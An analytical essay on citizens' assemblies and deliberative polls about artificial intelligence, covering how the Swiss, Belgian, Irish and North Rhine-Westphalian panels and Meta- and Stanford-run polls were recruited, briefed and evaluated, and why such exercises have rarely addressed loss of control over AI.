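The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random from the French-speaking parts of the country, balanced by sex and age group, from 16 upwards. A letter invited each person to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and say whether they would attend an assembly for four full days. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 volunteered, and the organisers picked 40 of them.

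About one in ten of the people invited answered, one in 40 volunteered and one in 175 took part. The EPFL AI Center attributes the low response partly to short deadlines and partly to the subject, which may have put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. If so, the process lost some of the people it most needed at the invitation stage, and later steps could not correct for their absence.

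The organisers used a weighted lottery to choose among the 177 volunteers, because a simple one would have reproduced whatever was unusual about them. They sorted the volunteers by age group, sex, education and political position, and set a target for each category using population statistics and the replies they had received. They then set each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would come as close as possible to all the targets at once. When someone selected couldn't come, the organisers drew a replacement the same way.

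Education shows how the weights work. About 87 of the volunteers had a university-level education and 90 did not. A simple lottery for the 40 places would have given each volunteer a 23% chance (40 in 177) and selected about 20 graduates on average. The assembly ended up with 15 graduates and 25 others. To get that split on average, an organiser would give each graduate a 17% chance (15 in 87) and each non-graduate a 28% chance (25 in 90). The real calculation is harder because it also covers the other criteria. For example, a right-wing volunteer without a degree would belong to two underrepresented groups and could get a higher chance for both reasons.

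| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Left (0–3 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4–7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The political rows leave out people who gave no position. Compared with the other respondents, volunteers had more education, were less often on the right and more often lived in Vaud, where EPFL is. The lottery more than removed the surplus of graduates, bringing their share below that among respondents, presumably because graduates had also been keener to answer the questionnaire. It corrected the political imbalance less. Three of the 37 members who gave a position put themselves on the right, only one fewer than it would have taken to match the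 respondents.

An assembly that matches the people who responded to the invitation may still not match the population. Vaud has more than 800,000 inhabitants and had nine members, while Jura has about 75,000 and had eight. EPFL AI Center attributes this to refusals, replacements and chance, but the organisers had also wanted a balance between cantons, which favours small ones. Most members had jobs and enough money, and they voted regularly. The questionnaire asked for people's opinion of AI, but the selection criteria did not include it. If people who like AI volunteered more readily, they would have been overrepresented in the assembly.

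### Four days in Lausanne

The assembly met on two weekends, two weeks apart. On the first morning, members talked in small groups about why they had come and how they used AI, and agreed on rules such as balanced speaking time and confidentiality. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL AI Center, then gave a lecture on the history of AI, how it works and Swiss projects, as well as the data, computing power and energy AI needs. Two members of the National Council (the lower house of parliament), one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, joined a discussion about regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology.

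The second day began with an exercise meant to make members notice who tends to speak most. Salathé returned for presentations and questions, along with Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology policy association. Members wrote down what they had learned and started naming the issues they thought important. After a preference vote, they ended the day with eight clusters of issues.

On the third day, members cut the eight issues to five, mostly by merging related ones. Five working groups took one issue each and wrote one or two objectives for it. On the last day, the groups wrote proposals addressed to either society or policymakers, the whole assembly debated them, and members voted where they had to choose. Staff made the final edits on a large screen in front of everyone, as a safeguard against an organiser changing the text afterwards.

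The assembly announced 20 proposals, although the English translation of the report contains only 19. On the role of the state, members asked for a new federal office for AI and lasting public funding for research. On access and education, they wanted teaching about AI for all ages and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres so that people keep meeting in person. On work, they proposed changes to unemployment insurance and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. On traceability, they wanted a label for work made by humans and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. On responsible practice, they proposed legislation, an independent audit body and a federal task force against cybercrime.

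Only some of these proposals are close to workable policy. A levy on providers that destroy jobs, for instance, needs a way to decide which provider destroyed which job, and one day of drafting leaves little time for that. The 39 members who completed the exit survey still gave the final report an average of 10.4 out of 11.

### A worry that produced no proposal

Before the assembly, the 734 survey respondents had rated six worries about AI. Most of those worries have an obvious counterpart in the proposals.

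| Worry | Very or extremely concerned | What the assembly proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking and other malicious use | 81% | A federal task force against cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | A label for human-made work |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection, legislation |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | No proposal of its own |
| Job losses | 59% | A levy on providers, help with changing careers |
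| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | An audit body to check ethical compliance |

The respondents' policy priorities make the gap in the fourth row look larger. Each person could choose up to two priorities, and 40% chose preventing uncontrolled AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. Preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9.1% of all choices, which means about 17% of respondents chose it. Yet the assembly's five issues included work but not loss of control.

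The members came closest to the subject in their preamble, where they say they don't want AI to make decisions for them and call for limits on its capacity to decide autonomously. They state this as a principle, without proposing a test for it or naming anyone to enforce it. None of their proposals includes independent safety testing of the most powerful models or an international agreement about them.

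The members may have been less worried than the survey respondents. They may also have sensibly chosen to spend their four days on what Switzerland can change, since it can rewrite its own unemployment insurance but can do little about models that companies build in California or China. On the third day, members dropped one theme as a separate issue, and the final report does not name it. They may therefore have discussed loss of control and decided to treat it only as a general principle.

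The briefing probably mattered as well, since the EPFL AI Center does not list loss of control among the lecture and discussion topics. Anyone can see why a scam or a lost job is bad, but a member who arrived with a vague unease about uncontrollable AI would have needed someone to explain how it might happen, why some experts doubt it and what a government could do. Members had little time to learn this because they had to start naming issues on the second day. The lack of a proposal on loss of control is therefore poor evidence that informed citizens think the danger is small.

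The proposal for lasting research funding should also have concerned the organisers. It names EPFL as a possible recipient, along with Apertus, a language model that EPFL researchers helped to build. EPFL's AI centre had hosted and co-funded the assembly, and its co-director had lectured on Swiss projects. The members might well have reached the same view with a different host, since 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. The members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people can't easily spot bias in a briefing when they don't know what it left out, and inviting an outside lecturer would have been a simple precaution.

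### Belgium, Ireland and North Rhine-Westphalia

The Belgian government did more to let members set the agenda. For Belgium's 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union, the foreign ministry brought together 60 people for three weekends between February and April. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, describes how they approached three broad questions: how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. The organisers began with demonstrations of 15 current uses of AI, collected members' questions, then asked experts to answer them. On the last weekend, another group of experts criticised the draft.

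The Belgian panel produced nine "key messages". Members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, people to stay involved throughout important decisions in medicine and war, and the EU to lead on global agreements. They were surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes as a low risk, and asked for them to be classified as high risk. Six days were evidently too few for a question as broad as AI's effect on the economic system. Members wrote that they had not reached a fully developed vision and asked for a separate panel on the subject, and one member questioned whether it belonged in the report at all.

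Ireland's jury had a narrower task. The Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry (IPPOSI) asked 24 people whether the country should use more AI in health care. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that the organisers drew the jurors by lot from 371 applicants, and that the jury met for six online sessions and one weekend in person between September and December 2024. The jurors supported early use of low-risk tools under human supervision, according to Medical Independent's *Regulation for AI in healthcare required sooner rather than later* (2025). The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that their 25 recommendations included a statutory regulator that could impose penalties, a separate complaints commissioner, and backup plans for AI failures.

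The voting rule in Ireland affected which ideas survived. Jurors chose between "love it", "like it", "live with it", "lament it" and "loathe it", and a recommendation passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three. When all 24 voted, that meant 20 people. A bold proposal that 19 jurors loved and five loathed would therefore fail, even though a mild one that 20 could live with would pass. Such a rule protects minorities from being overruled, but it also makes radical recommendations less likely, in either direction. The Irish process did include a minority report, according to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), a page by one juror's employer.

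The parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, commissioned an assembly on how digital progress and AI can help people live self-determined lives well into old age. *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, published by Mehr Demokratie, a group that campaigns for such assemblies, reports that 78 members met on eight days between April and June 2026. They recommended an AI chatbot as the central contact point for questions about long-term care, a single platform for care apps, and widespread use of robots in nursing homes to relieve staff. Members were asked how AI can help, so their proposals for more AI are unsurprising, but they also went beyond the question by recommending neighbourhood nurses and shared housing for several generations.

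In Belgium, 7.2% of the 16,200 people invited by post volunteered, compared with 7.5% of 5,000 in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia and 2.5% in Switzerland. The Swiss letter asked people to fill in a survey about AI first, which may have discouraged some who would have enjoyed the assembly.

### Who decides what members hear

Before a citizens' jury meets, its organisers can limit what it will discuss. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe asking a jury of Brussels residents to consider an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough for everyone. Because their research project was about AI, they told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary".

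The choice of experts narrowed the discussion further. The jurors heard a computer scientist and a legal scholar, but nobody from the city's energy-sharing schemes. Pop Stefanija and Heyman attribute that gap partly to logistics and partly to their own assumptions about who counts as an expert. Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would make decisions, but nobody could tell them because the system didn't exist. The jurors finished with seven principles, including fairness, privacy and transparency. Pop Stefanija and Heyman observe that this list is much like those experts write without consulting the public.

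Organisers can reasonably reply that somebody has to narrow the subject, because no group can discuss everything in three days. Many also have outside professionals run the meetings, as the Swiss and the Brussels researchers did, or appoint a committee to oversee the process. The Belgian committee included specialists in AI, public deliberation and government, and met four times. Ireland had an independent oversight panel.

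These safeguards work better against obvious bias than against omissions. In Brussels, the outside facilitators still followed the researchers' instruction. One member of the Irish panel was the national health service's chief clinical information officer, who brought useful knowledge but also worked for the body that would be using the AI.

Starting from members' own questions, as the Belgians did, seems the best protection, but it favours present dangers over future ones. Organisers can demonstrate a chatbot or a diagnostic tool, but not a superintelligent system that escapes human control. The Belgian organisers also deliberately left out explanations of how AI works, reasoning that citizens contribute social and human expertise. That is reasonable for discussing teaching or nursing, but it would have seriously hindered members in weighing loss of control, because many of the arguments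 depend on how developers train their models.

An organiser could reduce the problem by asking experts who disagree to write the briefing together, and by publishing it beforehand. Members could choose an extra witness after the first weekend. The two-week gap in the Swiss timetable would have been long enough to invite one.

### Small groups and large bills

For a group of 40, the margin of error on a vote is about 15 percentage points, even with a perfect lottery. A group that small may also miss a minority entirely. If 5% of the population holds some view, the chance that nobody in a random group of 40 shares it is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. The chance is 29% for a jury of 24 and 2% for a group of 78.

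Supporters usually say that an assembly serves a different purpose from a poll. In the EPFL AI Center's announcement, Nenad Stojanović, a University of Geneva professor who co-founded Demoscan, describes it as a way to turn intuitive opinion into reflective judgement, because participants have time, information and a neutral setting. This is a good reason to read the proposals and the arguments for them, but the proposals don't show what the Swiss public would want after four days of study, since another 40 people might have picked other issues.

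Some organisers don't try to match the country's population exactly. The Belgian organisers reserved about a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25, many of whom were about to vote in a European election for the first time. They also sent half of their invitation letters to socially and economically disadvantaged people, who tend to be less keen on citizen panels. This gives more of a voice to people whom politicians often hear least, but it makes the group's votes harder to interpret.

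Keeping members is as important as recruiting them. In Brussels the researchers picked 20 jurors from about 100 people found through online and street campaigns. Fourteen came to the first eight-hour session, twelve to the second and nine to the third. Paying the jurors and meeting at weekends were not enough to keep them all. The Belgian panel started with all 60 members and lost three. Its organisers phoned each person, arranged child care and offered hotel rooms to those living more than 100 kilometres away.

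Members' fees were probably a small part of the cost of the Belgian assembly. Each member received €320 for completing the three weekends, or about €53 a day, so the fees came to at most €19,200. The budget also had to cover 16,200 letters, a call centre, facilitators and work in more than one language. Staff time is easy to underestimate. nexus Institut, the contractor for the German assembly, says the project runs from November 2025 to December 2026, which is 14 months for eight days of meetings.

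A survey would reach many more people than an assembly for the same effort, but it would not give them time to learn or a reason to work out a compromise with strangers. The Swiss project combined a survey with an assembly with little extra effort, since the organisers had to send the letters anyway. The 137 volunteers who did not get a place could have served as a control group, as long as the analysis allowed for the lottery's weights.

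### Extinction and superintelligence

No minipublic appears to have taken existential risk or superintelligence as its main question. The Belgian panel came close at times. The introduction to its report includes a member's poem comparing AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom, and the panel cited agreements on nuclear weapons as a model for AI. But the global agreements it asked for covered ethics, including the use of AI in war, as well as climate and social justice.

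Some groups have consulted people about AI risk without choosing them by lottery. Project Save the World, a Canadian peace group, let people sign themselves up for its five-week "AI Risk Inquiry", which began in October 2025. In a discussion published as Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, one member of the inquiry called for measures to prevent disaster before AI reaches superintelligence. The recommendations the group later published begin with data centres' use of energy and water, followed by unemployment. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP 2023) reported on an "alignment assembly" about which AI risks to put first. It found that participants were more concerned about good governance than about any specific risk, and were anxious to avoid relying too much on technology that nobody understands.

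In September 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a much more ambitious plan. It calls for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The argument is based on the stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. In Landemore and Tang's version, the stag is AI that develops slowly enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing ahead.

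Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company values the shared, safe outcome at 10 and a lead at 3, and gets nothing if it slows down alone. Slowing down is then the better choice if the company thinks there is more than a 3/10 chance that its rivals will slow down too. So companies need to be reassured more than forced. Landemore and Tang say this reassurance requires a way to verify what rivals are doing and a witness all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators hired by the companies can reassure a foreign government, and see a role for the assembly here.

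The plan depends on those values. A company that values a lead at 12 would race even if it were certain that everyone else would slow down, and no witness's testimony could change that. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead is worth less than that if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether companies and governments agree depends on how dangerous they think the technology is, which is the point in dispute. A global assembly would also face all the difficulties seen in Switzerland on a far larger scale, including the choice of who gives the opening lecture.

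Dividing the work could make the task more manageable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that assemblies are well suited to setting out what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but not to working out what went wrong in a technical incident. That takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. Officials have to act in an emergency, but an assembly could decide in advance what they are allowed to do.

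On that view, an assembly on existential risk could leave others to forecast how likely a catastrophe is, and decide which rules it would want if the chance were 1 in 1,000 and which if it were 1 in 20. The members would still have to understand the difference between those two numbers, which most people find hard. It might help if a facilitator described them as one person in a large theatre and one person in a school classroom.

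## What do people think about AI after they have studied and discussed it?

A citizens' assembly can show what 40 people recommend after four days of study, but not how much the study changed their minds, or whether the rest of the country would change in the same way. The political scientist James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 to answer both questions. Participants in deliberative polls on AI have mostly left with a better opinion of the technology and a desire for stricter conditions on its use. But they discussed chatbots, smart glasses and public services, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would judge the risk of a catastrophe.

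### How a deliberative poll works

In October 2023 Meta held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with Fishkin's lab. The polling firm YouGov first surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in joining a weekend of online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group. In the end 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 people in the control group completed the second survey (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*).

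Participants received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, that set out policy proposals with arguments for and against each. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups, and each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views. Group discussions and expert sessions alternated through the weekend. Afterwards, participants and the control group answered the original questions again.

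The estimated effect of the event is

(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where P₁ and P₂ are the participants' average answers before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are the controls'. In a Norwegian poll by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, one question was whether the authorities should use AI to decide where in the country to settle refugees. Answers ran from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly). According to the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), the participants' average rose from 4.278 to 5.224 and the controls' from 4.188 to 4.256. The estimate is therefore

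(5.224 − 4.278) − (4.256 − 4.188) = 0.946 − 0.068 = 0.878,

or nearly nine-tenths of a point.

Comparing participants with controls made little difference to that result, but it can matter a great deal. In Meta's poll, American participants' support for letting chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The controls' support fell by 0.37 over the same weeks, so the event accounts for a fall of only about 0.60 points. In Brazil, participants' support fell by 1.06 while the controls' rose by 0.09, so the event accounts for a fall of 1.15, the largest effect in any of the four countries.

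Most opinions moved less. Chang and colleagues compared changes on 36 proposals in each of the four countries. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 were statistically significant (11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States). Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% threshold. The Stanford lab argues that the unchanged opinions are also worth noting, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is fair, although some people may have kept an opinion because they never engaged with the arguments.

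The formula works only if the two groups are comparable, which is doubtful because of no-shows. Only 39% of the people invited to Meta's poll took part, whereas 74% of the controls finished. As with a lottery for panel seats, a fair comparison includes everyone who was invited, but Meta's organisers sent the second questionnaire only to those who came. If the Brazilian no-shows changed just as the controls did, the average effect across all 1,061 people invited there was −1.148 × 336/1,061, or about −0.36. If researchers choose the control group at random and also survey the no-shows, they can measure that average directly, then divide it by the turnout rate to get a fair estimate of the effect on those who attended.

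### AI in Norwegian public services

Arnesen and colleagues held their poll in June and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, with 118 participants and 89 controls. The participants considered using AI to settle refugees, to choose which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and to decide which prisoners to parole. Each small group voted on two questions for the experts, and a moderator asked the most popular ones.

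| Use of AI | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +0.97 |

Since 4 is the midpoint, participants went from mild opposition to mild support on parole, where a bad decision can keep someone in prison or release someone dangerous. They still supported that use less than the other two. With so few participants, the size of each change is uncertain. In a regression in the supplement, the effect for sick leave is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.28, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.4.

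Participants also felt better informed. Their average rating of their own knowledge of AI improved by 0.39 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.01 for the controls. Arnesen and colleagues present this as experimental support for earlier surveys in which people who knew more about AI were more in favour of using it. But the event raised both support and self-rated knowledge, so the experiment can't show that one caused the other. A reassuring expert or a persuasive participant at the table could also have raised support. Self-ratings also don't measure how much people learned.

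The subject of the briefing probably affects people's opinions of AI more than the amount they learn. Norwegians who heard how an algorithm might place refugees became more favourable to AI, while the Harvard audience that heard arguments that AI could cause human extinction became more worried. The Norwegian result therefore doesn't show that public concern about AI comes from ignorance.

The sample overrepresented voters and people with higher education. Fewer than one in 100 of the 24,001 randomly drawn Norwegians ended up as participants or controls. According to national registers, 61% of those who joined had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn, and 81% had voted in the last election, compared with 69%. Weighting the results barely changed them, but the weights covered only age, sex and county, not education.

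According to fAIrgov's own project page, *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, the Research Council of Norway funded the project. No AI company was involved in the poll. The same team later surveyed 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. The administrators said they knew the most about AI and were the most supportive of using it to resettle refugees, while citizens said they knew the least and were the most sceptical. Administrators may also like such tools because the tools would save them work.

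### Polls with AI companies

The Stanford lab has organised most of the other deliberative polls on AI, usually with companies that sell AI. For Meta's next forum, in October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and a control group of about 1,000 answered the surveys. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers about them and were uncomfortable with agents that complete tasks without telling the user.

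In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held an "Industry-Wide Forum" on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to ask about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language.

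The same month, 319 Americans deliberated with Meta and the lab about AI glasses, which can film and interpret whatever the wearer sees. (About 250 people did the same in India; see Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*.) In the American report, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), support for letting users decide when the glasses record rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Opposition to letting the glasses decide rose by 18 points, from 54.7% to 72.7%. Over the weekend, the share with no opinion on that proposal fell by 9.4 points, the share in the middle by 6.4 and the share in favour by 2.2. On balance, then, most of the new opposition came from people who had been undecided, and little came from supporters. The report doesn't subtract the control group's changes, so these figures are less secure than the 2023 ones, which are net of such changes.

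The lab also tested what the Americans had learned. The share who could pick out the correct description of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, rose from 51% to 79%. For "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce, the share rose from 38% to 55%. But the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use only from 12% to 13%. That would be a serious gap in a poll on loss of control, because much of that argument is about what models learn in training.

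In each of ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, more participants also thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after the forum than before it. The gain was 1 percentage point in South Africa and about 12 in Turkey, again without subtracting the change in the control groups. Outside the forums, however, American opinion of AI worsened. Before the 2023 forum, 50% of the American participants thought AI had a positive effect, compared with 38% of a new group before the 2025 forum. After a weekend of deliberation, the 2025 group reached 47%, still below where the 2023 group had started.

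### How far to trust a sponsored poll

A company that sells AI benefits if its forum leaves people with a better opinion of the technology and a habit of using it. In 2023, the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab shares some of the companies' interest in the subject. *Understanding AI Adoption* describes an invitation-only symposium that the lab scheduled for July 2026 on what drives people to take up AI.

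The organisers' main safeguards are to have advisory committees vet the briefings, to present arguments for and against each proposal, and to include experts who disagree with one another. The Industry-Wide Forum's reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, and academics from two Indian universities. The results also seem too mixed to be advertising. In Spain in 2023, support for letting chatbots use past conversations rose by a net 0.9 points if the company told the user, and fell by 0.5 if it didn't. In the 2025 glasses poll, 87% of American participants found the event valuable, but 20% agreed that the discussion platform, which used AI to run the small groups, had sometimes tried to influence opinions.

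These safeguards protect the discussion, but the sponsor can still choose its topic. Participants rated five answers to who should make the rules for AI glasses in public places: individuals, companies, governments, the AI assistant itself, or nobody. A ban was not among them, although someone who wanted one could have favored letting governments decide. Likewise, a forum can show a company how people want a chatbot to treat their data without asking them whether the company should train a more powerful one.

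Meta's samples may also not represent whole countries, although Chang and colleagues write that the 2023 results apply to the general population of each country. YouGov recruits from panels that people choose to join, then weights the answers to match the population by age, sex and education. In July 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 18% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Among Meta's American participants three months later, about 60% had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event. The questions were worded differently and chatbot use was growing quickly, but a gap that large suggests that the forum attracted people who already liked technology.

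The lab's poll on Colorado's AI law dealt more directly with public policy. The law requires AI developers to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of discrimination, and the state had postponed its enforcement from February to June 2026, according to the trade publication Government Technology. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the law's proposals for AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports control groups of 273 and 67 people. It made sense to keep the two samples separate because Coloradans would live under the law, but with 52 people the margin of error on a vote is about 14 percentage points.

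### Reading or talking

Several parts of a deliberative poll could change someone's mind. The invitation may prompt people to follow the news, and they then read a briefing, question experts and talk with strangers. Subtracting the control group's change in opinion from the participants' change gives only the combined effect, so an organiser with a small budget can't tell from it which parts to keep.

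Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, separated the effect of the discussion sessions from the effects of the invitation and briefing. They ran an experiment inside a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, which had 133 participants drawn from 1,032 people interviewed, according to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*. Half the participants discussed expanding the local airport first and then sharing tax revenue between towns, and the other half discussed the same issues in reverse order. Halfway through, everyone had received the same invitation and briefing, but each half had discussed only one issue, so any difference between the halves must have come from the sessions.

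The sessions had little effect on opinions about the airport, which residents had long argued about, but a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few had considered. Similarly, the people at Harvard who were new to AI risk changed their views most. The experiment suggests that deliberation on loss of control could change many minds now, but fewer as the subject becomes a familiar political argument. It can't separate the effects of the small groups from those of the expert panels, because each half had both.

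Other researchers have compared the effect of information alone with that of information plus deliberation. In a national experiment in Tanzania on what to do with the country's natural gas, Sandefur, Birdsall, Fishkin and Moyo (2022) found that people who received information and deliberated together changed their opinions more than people who only received information. In an Australian citizens' jury on a road through a rainforest, however, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that the jurors' views changed mostly before the formal discussion began, while they were visiting the site, reading and hearing witnesses.

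These findings may be compatible. The Australian jurors knew they would soon have to discuss the road with one another, and people probably read more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. The Tanzanians who received only information had no discussion to prepare for. If this explanation is right, an organiser who cut the discussion to save money would also make the briefing less effective.

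A cleaner test would randomly assign people to a briefing, a discussion, both or neither. In an invented example, support for a law rises by 4 points with the briefing alone, 2 with the discussion alone, 9 with both and 1 with neither. Compared with neither, the briefing alone adds 3 points and the discussion alone adds 1, but the two together add 8, so half of that increase comes from combining them. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI risk.

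Discussion may also help people see what they disagree about, even if they go on disagreeing. Suppose people rank three policies for powerful AI: a ban, licensing and no rules. A third prefer them in that order, a third prefer licensing, then no rules, then a ban, and a third prefer no rules, then a ban, then licensing. Two-thirds then prefer a ban to licensing, two-thirds prefer licensing to no rules, and two-thirds prefer no rules to a ban, so no policy beats both of the others. This cycle can't arise if everyone sees the policies as running from strict to lax and likes each one less the further it is from their favourite. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) found that deliberative polls tend to bring people's rankings closer to fitting a shared scale like this, especially on less familiar issues.

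### Briefing people without a discussion

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland runs online surveys in which people read a briefing and opposing arguments but don't discuss them with anyone. In its survey *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 1,202 adults did this in July and August 2025, taking about 20 minutes each. One proposal they considered would require AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass tests before general use. Respondents read five arguments for it and five against, rated each one, and then gave their own view.

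Arguments on both sides convinced most respondents. Each argument for testing convinced between 77% and 84% of them, and each argument against it convinced between 59% and 69%. Since 83% were convinced by the first argument in favour and 60% by the first one against, at least 43% must have been convinced by both. They may have seen merit on each side, or tended to agree with whatever they had just read. In the end, 79% favoured the tests, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents, and 78% supported government audits of AI programs already in use.

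The respondents gave their view of each proposal only after reading about it, so the survey can't show whether the briefing changed any opinions. It may not have changed many. In an ordinary Quinnipiac poll a year later, 86% of Americans wanted independent safety standards for AI companies without having read any arguments, although the question was different. The survey also drew its sample from online panels that anyone can join, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Asking a randomly chosen group the same questions without the briefing would show how much it changes people's answers, at little extra cost.

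A survey that briefs respondents before questioning them can cheaply reach a thousand people, and nobody in it can dominate a group. It also shows which arguments people find weak, which would help organisers of debates. But respondents can't ask what a term means or object that an argument misses the point. They can also call two conflicting arguments convincing without having to reconcile them, which is harder to do in a discussion, where someone may ask how both can be right.

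On AI risk, a survey of this kind could work well for questions about values and policy. The Maryland briefing spends a few sentences on the fear that highly autonomous AI could escape human control and the view that such fears are exaggerated. People can learn from this that a dispute exists, but they can hardly judge who is right.

### When like-minded people deliberate

Discussion can also make people's judgment worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that after talking, members of a group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view most of them started with. If most members lean one way, most of the arguments they raise will favor that side, so each member hears new reasons for the group's view and few against it. People also adjust their opinions so that the others will think well of them.

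Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado in 2005. They had small groups of residents discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, with people from Boulder, a liberal city, meeting separately from people from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. After talking, the liberal groups were more liberal and the conservative groups were more conservative, and the views within each group were more alike.

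Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll removes the conditions that cause this. The organisers mix people with different views, the briefing and the experts cover both sides, a moderator keeps anyone from taking over, and participants answer in private without having to agree. *Deliberative Distortions?*, which Fishkin wrote with Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and Kyu Hahn, treats deliberation as a matter of degree and says most everyday conversation involves little of it. They examined 2,601 combinations of small group and issue from 21 deliberative polls, and found no regular or strong movement towards the extremes.

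Deliberation in mixed groups may bring political opponents closer together. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues studied a weekend at which more than 500 American voters discussed national policy. Democrats and Republicans generally moved towards each other on the issues that most divided them.

Fishkin has an obvious stake in these results, and the Stanford lab's researchers evaluate their own method in most of the studies described here, including the Norwegian one. Some independent evidence comes from *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019), which studied a large event on the American federal budget where the organisers assigned people to tables at random. The other people at a table affected how participants' views changed, but not in the way Sunstein's law predicts.

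Sunstein and Fishkin are largely describing different groups, and both may be right about their own. For an organiser, their disagreement matters less than which kind of group an event will attract. Moving toward the middle also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If one side thinks an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance and the other 30%, meeting at 15% will make the discussion friendlier, but one of them may have been right to begin with.

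### What panel audiences miss

Most people at a panel get no briefing beforehand and only listen. The New Haven results suggest that a good panel could still shift opinions on an unfamiliar risk, but that shift shouldn't be treated as the considered view that a deliberative poll is designed to measure.

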